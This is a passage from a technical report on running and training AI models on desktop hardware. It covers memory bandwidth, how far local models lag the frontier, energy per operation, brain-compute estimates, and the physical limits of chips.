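The machine generates about 8 tokens per second, which is roughly as fast as most people read. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the machine does 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.2% of its dense rating. An exaFLOP/s chip with the same memory would generate text no faster, because memory limits the speed.

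| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Top speed on the 70-billion-parameter model | Share of dense FP4 rating used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 7.8 tokens per second | 0.2% |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | model does not fit | – |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 1,200 GB/s | 34 | – |
| DGX Station | 7,100 GB/s | 203 | 0.2% |

These are upper limits, since real machines never use their full bandwidth for weights. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, tested Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b on the Spark and confirmed that bandwidth was the main bottleneck. It judged the Spark suitable for prototyping and experiments with models of this size.

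The Station has a similar problem with the largest models. NVIDIA advertises it for models with up to a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes, about twice the Station's fast memory, so about half of them must be stored in the slower LPDDR5X. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, or 16 gigabytes. If half of those gigabytes come from the slower memory, reading them takes 20 milliseconds and limits the Station to about 50 tokens per second. With enough fast memory for the whole model, the limit would be about 440. Fifty tokens per second is still fast enough for a conversation, so a person with $175,000 can already run a trillion-parameter model at home.

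### How far desktop models lag behind the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match the performance of the best AI models. It selected the best open models that would fit on the top card of the time, with a limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to these models' scores and another to the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

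| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, an LG model that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74% in July 2025.

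Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The results give some support to this, because the lag is longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four benchmarks without a fixed set of questions. But that lag was shrinking, because the small models' LM Arena ratings were rising by 125 points a year and the frontier's by 80.

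The size limits are also based on short conversations. Epoch AI allows 8,000 tokens of context, whose cache takes up 6.6 of the card's 30 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would need about 15 gibibytes, which would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. On the same assumptions, the cache for a 100,000-token coding session would not fit on the card, though many newer models store their context more compactly.

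Epoch AI's later data allow a rough check on whether the lag held in 2026. The hosted version of Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best model in the world had reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, which puts the lag at 11 months, though the range around Qwen's score is consistent with anything from 3 to 14 months. The lag on benchmarks has probably stayed under about a year, but there is no sign that it has shrunk.

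Machines with more memory can run models closer to the frontier. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a Spark, it matched the best models from roughly eight months earlier on the same index. The largest open models need something like a Station, and since January 2026 they have lagged the frontier by an average of four months. That gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

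### Long tasks

These indexes rely heavily on questions with short answers, and there is less evidence on how well the models do long tasks as agents. Large open models seem to have become useful for such tasks during 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

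Even these models are further behind in some specialised skills than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A model that fits on one gaming card is presumably even further behind.

The evidence on how far small models trail the frontier is mixed. According to Neoteric (2026), a blog on local AI, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 scored 77.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, when Anthropic's best public model scored 87.6%. That is impressive for a model running on a single card, but SWE-bench Verified is a popular public test, the kind on which tuning would most inflate a small model's score. Ahmad Osman, who works on local AI, was more cautious in his 2026 talk *The Desktop Frontier*. He forecast that a model running on one RTX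 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in about 18 months. GLM 5.2 was already behind the frontier, so his forecast implies a total lag of well over a year and a half. For long agentic work, a lag of one to two years is more plausible than Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months.

### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tried to measure directly how much useful work a desktop gets out of its electricity, which FLOP/J doesn't measure. They ran more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on local and data-centre chips. The test set had about a million queries, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and nearly all the rest reasoning problems. They divided each model's average accuracy by the average power the chip drew while the model answered.

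An answer to a question with a known solution counted as accurate if it was correct. In ordinary chat, another language model compared the answer with one from Qwen3-235B, and a win or a tie counted as accurate. The paper calls this a comparison with the frontier, but Qwen3-235B, a large model, was only the best open one at the time, so the chat results make the small models look somewhat better than a true frontier comparison would.

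The table pairs the best local model of each year with a leading local chip. The last column is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.0008 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 | 171 W |

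Intelligence per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. The hardware factor reflects only the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts, because the measure does not include speed. A chip that took twice as long to answer at the same power would get the same score. Accuracy per joule accounts for the time taken, and it rose by a factor of 18, with a factor of 3.1 from the models and 5.9 from the hardware.

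Neither measure can keep growing at this pace on the same queries. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so better models can raise it from 71.3% by at most a factor of 1.4. Further progress would mean answering harder questions, or using smaller models to give the same answers with less energy.

The paper claims that local models can handle 88.7% of the queries. A query counts as handled if any of the 20-odd models got it right, so the figure assumes a perfect way of choosing the right model each time. With ten answer options, as in MMLU-Pro, at least one of twenty models answering at random would be right 88% of the time. The 71.3% for a single model is a better guide to what a desktop owner would get. The best single local model succeeded on 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 64.9% of the main set of reasoning problems.

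Local hardware was less efficient than data-centre hardware, even when both handled one query at a time. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip, delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max on the same models. Batching 64 queries on data-centre chips multiplied accuracy per joule by another 11 to 20. Multiplying these ranges gives the data centre an advantage of roughly 18 to 46 times, in line with the 29-fold difference calculated earlier for a hundred users sharing one chip.

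Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless find that moving easy queries to local machines could save energy overall. They simulated a day with 80 million queries, sending the easy ones to small models on an M4 Max and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A system that routed queries correctly 80% of the time used 64% less energy than one that sent every query to the large model. They attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, not to the local hardware. A data centre could save even more by running the same small models in large batches, so privacy, control and cost to the user are probably stronger reasons than energy to use a desktop.

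Each of these queries takes a single exchange. The same broad patterns, including the data-centre chips' advantage, appeared in an extension to two tests of multi-step work, GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in 2024 and 2025. It attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. This fall in price does not by itself mean that desktops will catch up with data centres.

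Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why that doesn't follow. They describe training as two conversions. Hardware turns an investment i, in dollars, into a number of operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is how many operations a dollar buys, and f_a is how much performance the operations produce. As either improves, the investment needed for a given level of performance falls, which the paper calls the access effect, and the performance available for a given investment rises, which it calls the performance effect.

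Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. A company with $10 million can afford the capability after two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can afford it after eight. By then, the laboratory that first trained it can spend another $100 million on a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

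Better FLOP/J also speeds up data centres. A 100-megawatt data centre has 200,000 times the power of a 500-watt desktop, so if their chips are equally efficient, it has 200,000 times the computing speed, however efficient the chips become. If desktops reached exascale, such a data centre would perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP/s. The gap may widen, because the largest companies keep spending more. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021. Leading developers also keep some of their best algorithms secret.

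The paper discusses several exceptions to the argument. On some tasks, performance has a ceiling. Programs were reading handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger computer can improve accuracy only slightly and everyone else can catch up. In contests such as financial trading, however, even a small lead may be worth a great deal, and the largest investors would keep their advantage even close to a ceiling.

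The basic model also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption that is later relaxed. This matters greatly for desktops because every model tested on the machines above came from a company that trained it on far larger hardware and released the weights. Open releases let desktop owners use models without paying to train them, and are the main reason the lag is about a year instead of many years. If companies stopped releasing weights, more efficient desktops would do much less to spread new capabilities.

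Desktop machines become a concern once they can run models capable of serious harm, even if those models trail the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest developers to reach that level of capability first, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare, for example by using the strongest models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works everywhere, since defence may be much harder than attack in biology.

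The time available may be short. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from its study of gaming cards that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. This is probably too strong for long agentic tasks, where small models seem to be further behind, but even a two-year delay would put today's frontier capabilities on a gaming card well before 2036.

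## How much computation capable AI needs

The models that run on today's desktops need far less than an exaFLOP/s, but they trail the best AI systems, so they don't show how much computation a more capable system would need. The human brain, a separate source of evidence, produces general intelligence on about 20 watts, a twelfth of what a DGX Spark can draw.

### Estimates from the brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform cognitive tasks as well as the brain. Carlsmith wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of making the estimate.

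He relies most on the mechanistic method, which counts signals between brain cells. The brain has around 100 billion neurons, joined at 10^14 to 10^15 contact points called synapses. A neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, and each firing sends a signal through its synapses, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, reproducing all of them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

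The functional method takes the computation software needs to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. For example, if an image-recognition program did the work of a tenth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain would be ten times the program's FLOP/s. Carlsmith trusts this method less because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. He treats its results as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

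The limit method sets an upper bound using the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough power for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than the equivalent of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The communication method, which Carlsmith only sketches, starts from how much information neurons send one another.

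Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. An exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s) is a thousand times the first figure and ten times the top of the mechanistic range, but his probabilities leave some chance that it would be too little.

The neuroscience behind these numbers is weak, as Carlsmith stresses. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but at the time of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Until there is evidence either way, some experts assume that a simple model of a neuron is adequate, while others assume that all the cell's chemistry matters. Carlsmith suspects that the people he interviewed leaned towards low estimates. However, a computer doesn't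 have to work the way the brain does and might do the same tasks with fewer operations.

Current AI makes the low estimates easier to believe. Kimi K2 uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens per second on a DGX Station, which is below Carlsmith's range. It can't do everything a person can, but neither its computing needs nor the estimates for the brain give much reason to think that running capable AI requires 10^18 FLOP/s.

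### The brain's efficiency compared with chips

Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s by 20 watts gives the brain an efficiency of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

| System | FLOP/s | Power | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10^13 | 20 W | 5 × 10^11 |
| Brain, central estimate | 10^15 | 20 W | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, high estimate | 10^17 | 20 W | 5 × 10^15 |
| H100 chip, FP16 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 |
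| DGX Station, FP4 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1,600 W | 9.4 × 10^12 |
| Rubin chip, FP4 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1,800 W | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| Exascale desktop | 10^18 | 500 W | 2 × 10^15 |

On the central estimate, the brain is nearly three times as efficient as a Rubin chip and five times as efficient as a DGX Station. An exascale desktop would have to be 40 times as efficient as the brain. But the range of estimates is wide enough to reverse any of these comparisons. The brain is less efficient than an H100 on the low estimate, and more efficient than the exascale target on the high one.

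Even an exact figure would be hard to compare with a datasheet, because the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. 10^15 is the number of operations a computer might need to get the same results. Synapses also seem to be fairly imprecise: AI researcher Jacob Cannell cites measurements equivalent to about five bits, which makes FP4 or FP8 a better match than FP16.

The brain also avoids most of the data movement that dominates a chip's power use, because each synapse both stores a value and computes with it. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) calculates that a GPU would use about 3,000 joules to read 10^15 bits of synaptic strengths from memory three centimetres away, or 300 kilowatts to do so 100 times a second. At the 5 picojoules per bit used earlier for memory, reading them all once takes 5,000 joules, so a 500-watt desktop could do it once every ten seconds. The desktop would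 also need 125 terabytes of memory, about 170 times as much as a DGX Station has.

Finally, the brain is slow. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, whereas a chip's clock ticks around two billion times a second. This slowness lets neurons work at around 70 millivolts, a tenth of a typical chip's supply voltage, so charging the same capacitance takes a hundredth of the energy. The brain makes up for its slowness with an enormous number of synapses working in parallel.

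### Whether the brain is near the physical limits

Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency physics allows for a computer of its size. He infers that GPUs also have little room to improve, and in 2022 he expected their energy efficiency to rise by less than another factor of ten. If he is right, an exascale desktop probably can't use conventional circuits.

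The Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, applies to a bit that comes out wrong half the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) Cannell calculates that a reliable bit takes between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. He models a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to pass the bit on. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about what wires on real chips use. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring that carries about 10 bits per second, so by this calculation its wiring needs about one watt.

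Cannell assumes that each signal at a synapse is an analogue multiplication, in which the number of charged particles represents the size of a value. Eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, because with fewer, random variation would hide small differences. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second need 0.1 to 1 watt. Adding the wiring gives a minimum of one or two watts, and he puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts.

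*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes every step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit needs an energy barrier, but physics allows a computer to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue, and a digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle take less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

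Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the full energy of every bit into heat, as brains and commercial chips do. He agreed that he should say so more consistently. This is a large concession, because it changes a claim about physics into one about engineering.

The dispute over wires is more relevant to a desktop because it concerns ordinary wires in ordinary chips. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023) argues that wires waste energy because they share a voltage with transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the electrical noise. Energy depends on the square of the voltage, so using 500 millivolts for both makes the wires use about half a million times more energy than necessary.

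Byrnes also rejects the idea that bits pass along a wire from segment to segment. When the voltage rises at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, it rises along the whole wire almost at once, and nothing gets copied along the way. He attributes the match between Cannell's figures and real chips to the voltage that chipmakers use. At half a volt, the standard formula for a wire's capacitance gives energies in the same range, but at a lower voltage Cannell's figures would no longer match.

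*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reproduces a calculation by a participant called spxtr, who tested Cannell's figure against a real cable. A one-watt signal sent through 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable loses 0.906 watts as heat. According to information theory, the remaining signal can carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below Cannell's lower figure. The cable is almost three centimetres thick, so the result doesn't show how to wire a chip, but it does rule out a universal minimum of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

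Gietelink Oldenziel organised a prize for the best technical arguments in the debate. He had given a talk on Cannell's view and ended up much more sceptical of it, though he describes his judgement as a layman's. Still, the objections are strong, and Cannell's figures are not physical limits.

Byrnes's pessimism about practical chips is better supported. He lists several ways to run wires at lower voltages, such as a tiny voltage converter for every transistor or mechanical switches, and thinks some are physically sound. But he doesn't expect any of them in commercial chips soon, and IBM seems to have abandoned its work on one kind of converter.

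Chips can be more efficient than the brain, though. Not counting main memory, NVIDIA's low-voltage test chip was nearly twice as efficient as the central estimate for the brain. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the likely ceiling for conventional chips at around 100 times the brain's efficiency.

### Running a model and training one

Training takes far more computation than running the finished model, because it consists of running the model over and over and adjusting it each time. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition model that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

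Suppose a desktop has a peak speed of one exaFLOP/s and training keeps it 40% busy, so it does 4 × 10^17 operations per second. OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* For a run of about that size,

2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^17 FLOP/s) = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 1.6 years

At 500 watts, the run would use about 7,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in eight months.

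| Model | Year | Training computation (FLOP) | Time on an exascale desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 45 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.5 months |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 1.6 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 40 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | just under 80 years |

Grok 4's training run, by Elon Musk's company xAI, was still the largest known to Epoch AI in July 2026. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an estimate, since AI companies don't publish the details of their training. It comes from Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run used 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days. If those were Blackwell chips with a peak of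 2.5 × 10^15 FP16 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, the total would be between 8 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, which is consistent with the estimate.

A real desktop would probably be slower. Its exaFLOP/s would almost certainly be in FP4, and developers still do much of their training in FP8, which runs at half the speed on a chip like Rubin. At that speed, the GPT-4 run would take more than three years. Training a model also takes more memory than running it. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the latest corrections to them, and running averages of past corrections. A trillion-parameter model would need about 16 terabytes, more than twenty times what the DGX Station has.

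Adapting a model that somebody else has trained takes much less computation than training one from scratch. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so tuning it on a billion tokens of new material would take about 2 × 10^20 operations. An exascale desktop could do that in eight minutes if it had enough memory. Its owner could therefore change a powerful open model quickly, for instance to remove its safeguards, despite being unable to train such a model from scratch.

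Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. If that is right, a person's brain performs 10^24 operations in its first 32 years, far fewer than were used to train GPT-6 Astra. An exascale desktop could do as many in a month. This comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the structure of the newborn brain, but it still suggests that training methods that need much less computation may be possible.

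### The effect of better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of about six every year. This is difficult to measure because a benchmark can't distinguish between new models once they all score nearly 100% on it.

To get around this, Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in one statistical framework. The framework rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, much as chess sites rate players and puzzles. A model scores close to random guessing on a benchmark rated far above it, close to 100% on one rated far below it, and somewhere in between when the two ratings are similar. This makes models comparable even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.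 With data on training computation, the researchers could separate the gains due to larger training runs from those due to better methods.

The estimates that Barnett collected range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. The lowest, for 2012 to 2023, covers pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. The highest comes from comparing the smallest training runs that reached given benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025. It includes later stages of training, which have improved a great deal, but it also counts small models that learned from the output of larger ones or that developers tuned to the benchmarks. It also varies enormously with the score chosen. A factor between 3 and 10 seems more reasonable for someone training a model independently.

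If the computation needed to match GPT-4 has fallen by a factor of six each year since the model came out in 2023, three years of progress have cut it to about 10^23 operations, and the desktop would take less than three days. At a factor of three, it would take three weeks. The next table shows how long the same desktop would need to match GPT-6 Astra after more years of progress.

| Years of progress | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
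|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 years | 79 years | 79 years |
| 1 | 26 years | 13 years | 16 months |
| 2 | 9 years | 2.2 years | 8 days |
| 3 | 2.9 years | 4.4 months | 3 hours |
| 5 | 4 months | 4 days | 3 seconds |

The highest rate can't last five years, because it would then allow a frontier model to be trained in three seconds. The slower rates must also end eventually, though it is unclear when. But even a threefold annual gain that stopped in 2031 would put today's largest known training run within reach of an exascale desktop in 2036, at least for the arithmetic required.

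Progress this fast also makes very long runs pointless, because a run that starts later can use better methods. Suppose the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year and somebody wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of T years does work proportional to T, but its methods are T years old when it finishes, which divides the value of that work by g^T. The best length is therefore 1/ln g years, or about 11 months at a factor of three and 7 months at a factor of six. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest sensible run for AI companies, but also accounts for cheaper hardware and growing budgets. In 7 to 11 months, the desktop would do about 10^25 operations, a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's total.

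Training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects the trend to continue through 2030. If it does, the largest run that year will take around 6 × 10^29 operations, or 50,000 years on an exascale desktop. Better algorithms won't close the gap between the desktop and the frontier, because large companies can use them too. An exascale desktop would let its owner train models like those of several years earlier, but not frontier models. In December 2025, the world's largest data centre could already do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

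## Physical limits on energy per operation

A computer performing an exaFLOP/s on 500 watts can use only half a femtojoule per operation. A Rubin chip uses about 51 femtojoules per FP4 operation, roughly a hundred times too much, but the thermodynamic minimum is less than a thousandth of a femtojoule. Voltage and wires mainly determine how much of that gap conventional chips can close.

### Landauer's principle

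In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. A gas with a single molecule shows why. Put the molecule in a box, and let the left half of the box stand for 0 and the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means making it 0 whatever it was before. One way is to let the molecule roam the whole box and then push it into the left half with a piston. At temperature T, the molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V on the walls of a volume V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Slowly halving the volume therefore takes work of

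∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin (27°C), this heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erasure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the inverse, 3.48 × 10^20 erasures per joule.

Ordinary logic gates erase information all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, and the circuit keeps no record of which. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors. If each of them erased one bit per operation, an FP4 operation would need at least

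300 × 2.9 × 10^-21 J = 8.6 × 10^-19 J

and an exaFLOP/s would need 0.86 watts. The 500-watt budget is about 580 times as large.

By this count, Rubin uses 60,000 times the minimum energy. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) puts digital accelerators at 10^7 times their Landauer benchmark. Its estimate is probably higher because it counts about one erasure per operation instead of hundreds. Either way, Landauer's principle does not rule out an exascale desktop.

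No working computer could reach the minimum, because the piston would have to move so slowly that the gas stayed in equilibrium throughout. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that any computation that finishes in a finite time must use more. A switch can use less than the minimum only by making mistakes. Gammaitoni analysed this tradeoff in *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (2011). An erasure that may fail one time in ten needs only about half of kT ln 2.

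### The cost of a reliable switch

The chance that thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT) per attempt, or one half at the Landauer limit. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which makes about 5 × 10^27 opportunities for error in a year. Keeping the expected number of errors to one a year takes a barrier of

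E = kT × ln(5 × 10^27) ≈ 64 kT

That is about 90 times the Landauer limit. Further reliability is cheap, since making errors a million times rarer adds only 14 kT.

Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, estimate that the practical minimum is about 100 kT per switch, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is a thousandth of a femtojoule). An operation that uses 300 such switches would take 0.12 femtojoules, so an exaFLOP/s would need 124 watts, which is low enough for a desktop computer. They add that neural networks tolerate some errors and could run on less energy than this. That may be true of the arithmetic, but a flipped bit in the circuits that control the chip could ruin the whole calculation.

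Real transistors use far more energy than the reliability floor. Mamaluy and colleagues simulated a state-of-the-art transistor and found a switching energy of 30 to 50 attojoules, about a hundred times the floor. Charging its gate capacitance of only 64 attofarads to 0.7 volts takes 31 attojoules.

Wires add almost as much energy as transistors. An H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches. At one femtofarad per five micrometres, that wire has a capacitance of 48 attofarads and takes 24 attojoules to charge at 0.7 volts. Mamaluy and colleagues likewise estimate that transistors and wires each account for up to about half of a chip's energy.

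If a switch uses 40 attojoules in the transistor and 24 in its wire, an operation with 300 switches uses 19 femtojoules. At that rate, an exaFLOP/s would draw 19 kilowatts, not counting memory. This rough estimate agrees well with NVIDIA's 4-bit test chip, which used about 10 femtojoules per operation at 0.46 volts and would use about 24 at 0.7 volts.

### Why the voltage stays near 0.7 volts

Switching energy (CV²) depends on the square of the supply voltage, so a chip with today's transistors and wires could meet the 500-watt target if its supply fell from 0.7 volts to about 0.11. Chipmakers have tried hard to lower supply voltage. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay co-written by Tahir Ghani of Intel, reports that it fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 in about 2005, which cut switching energy 17-fold for the same capacitance. The fall from 1.2 to 0.7 volts over the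 next twenty years cut it only threefold.

Leakage is the obstacle, as it was for Dennard scaling. Even in an ideal conventional transistor at room temperature, lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts reduces the current only tenfold, so a low supply voltage leaves little difference between on and off. The theoretical minimum for a working logic gate is

V_min = 2(kT/q) × ln(1 + S / (ln 10 × kT/q))

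where q is the charge of an electron and S is the number of millivolts needed for each tenfold change in current. With S at its ideal value of 60, the minimum is 36 millivolts. At that voltage a transistor conducts only four times as much current when on as when off, and a chip with billions of them would make errors constantly.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* cites a more practical estimate of 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage tolerable and 0.3 drives enough current for a useful speed. Manufacturers are approaching this voltage slowly. Lammers, a contributing writer at Semiconductor Digest, reports that the transistors in TSMC's 2-nanometre process do especially well below 0.6 volts, where they gain 20% in speed. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.6 saves about a quarter of the energy.

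Ghani and his co-author call for a new kind of transistor that works below 0.3 volts, which would use less than a fifth of the energy. The candidates switch more steeply than the 60-millivolt rule permits. Some put a ferroelectric material in the gate to amplify the effect of a change in voltage, while others let electrons tunnel through the barrier instead of climbing over it. Tunnelling transistors have had weak currents for years, and none of the candidates has replaced the ordinary transistor in mainstream chips.

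### Epoch AI's model of the ceiling

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 how efficient conventional digital chips could eventually become. Their model adds the energy of the transistors that switch during an operation to the energy of the wires they charge:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q_S, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Earlier estimates of the minimum for reliable switching |
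| N_T, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, without and with overhead |
| C_L, capacitance of wire per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | A tenfold improvement, or today's value |
| L, average length of wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| N, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One wire per switch |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Studies of low-voltage circuits, and an industry forecast |

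The number of switches comes from a published circuit for multiplying two 4-bit integers. The circuit has 16 AND gates of 6 transistors each, 8 full adders of 28 and 4 half adders of 12, or 368 transistors in total. The researchers round this down to 300 because designers can often merge parts. Usually only about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in each cycle, so the lowest plausible number of switches is 30.

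Real processors carry much more circuitry than a bare 16-bit multiplier. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve FP16, that is about ten times as many as the multiplier needs. The upper limit of 3,000 allows for the same tenfold overhead and assumes that every transistor switches.

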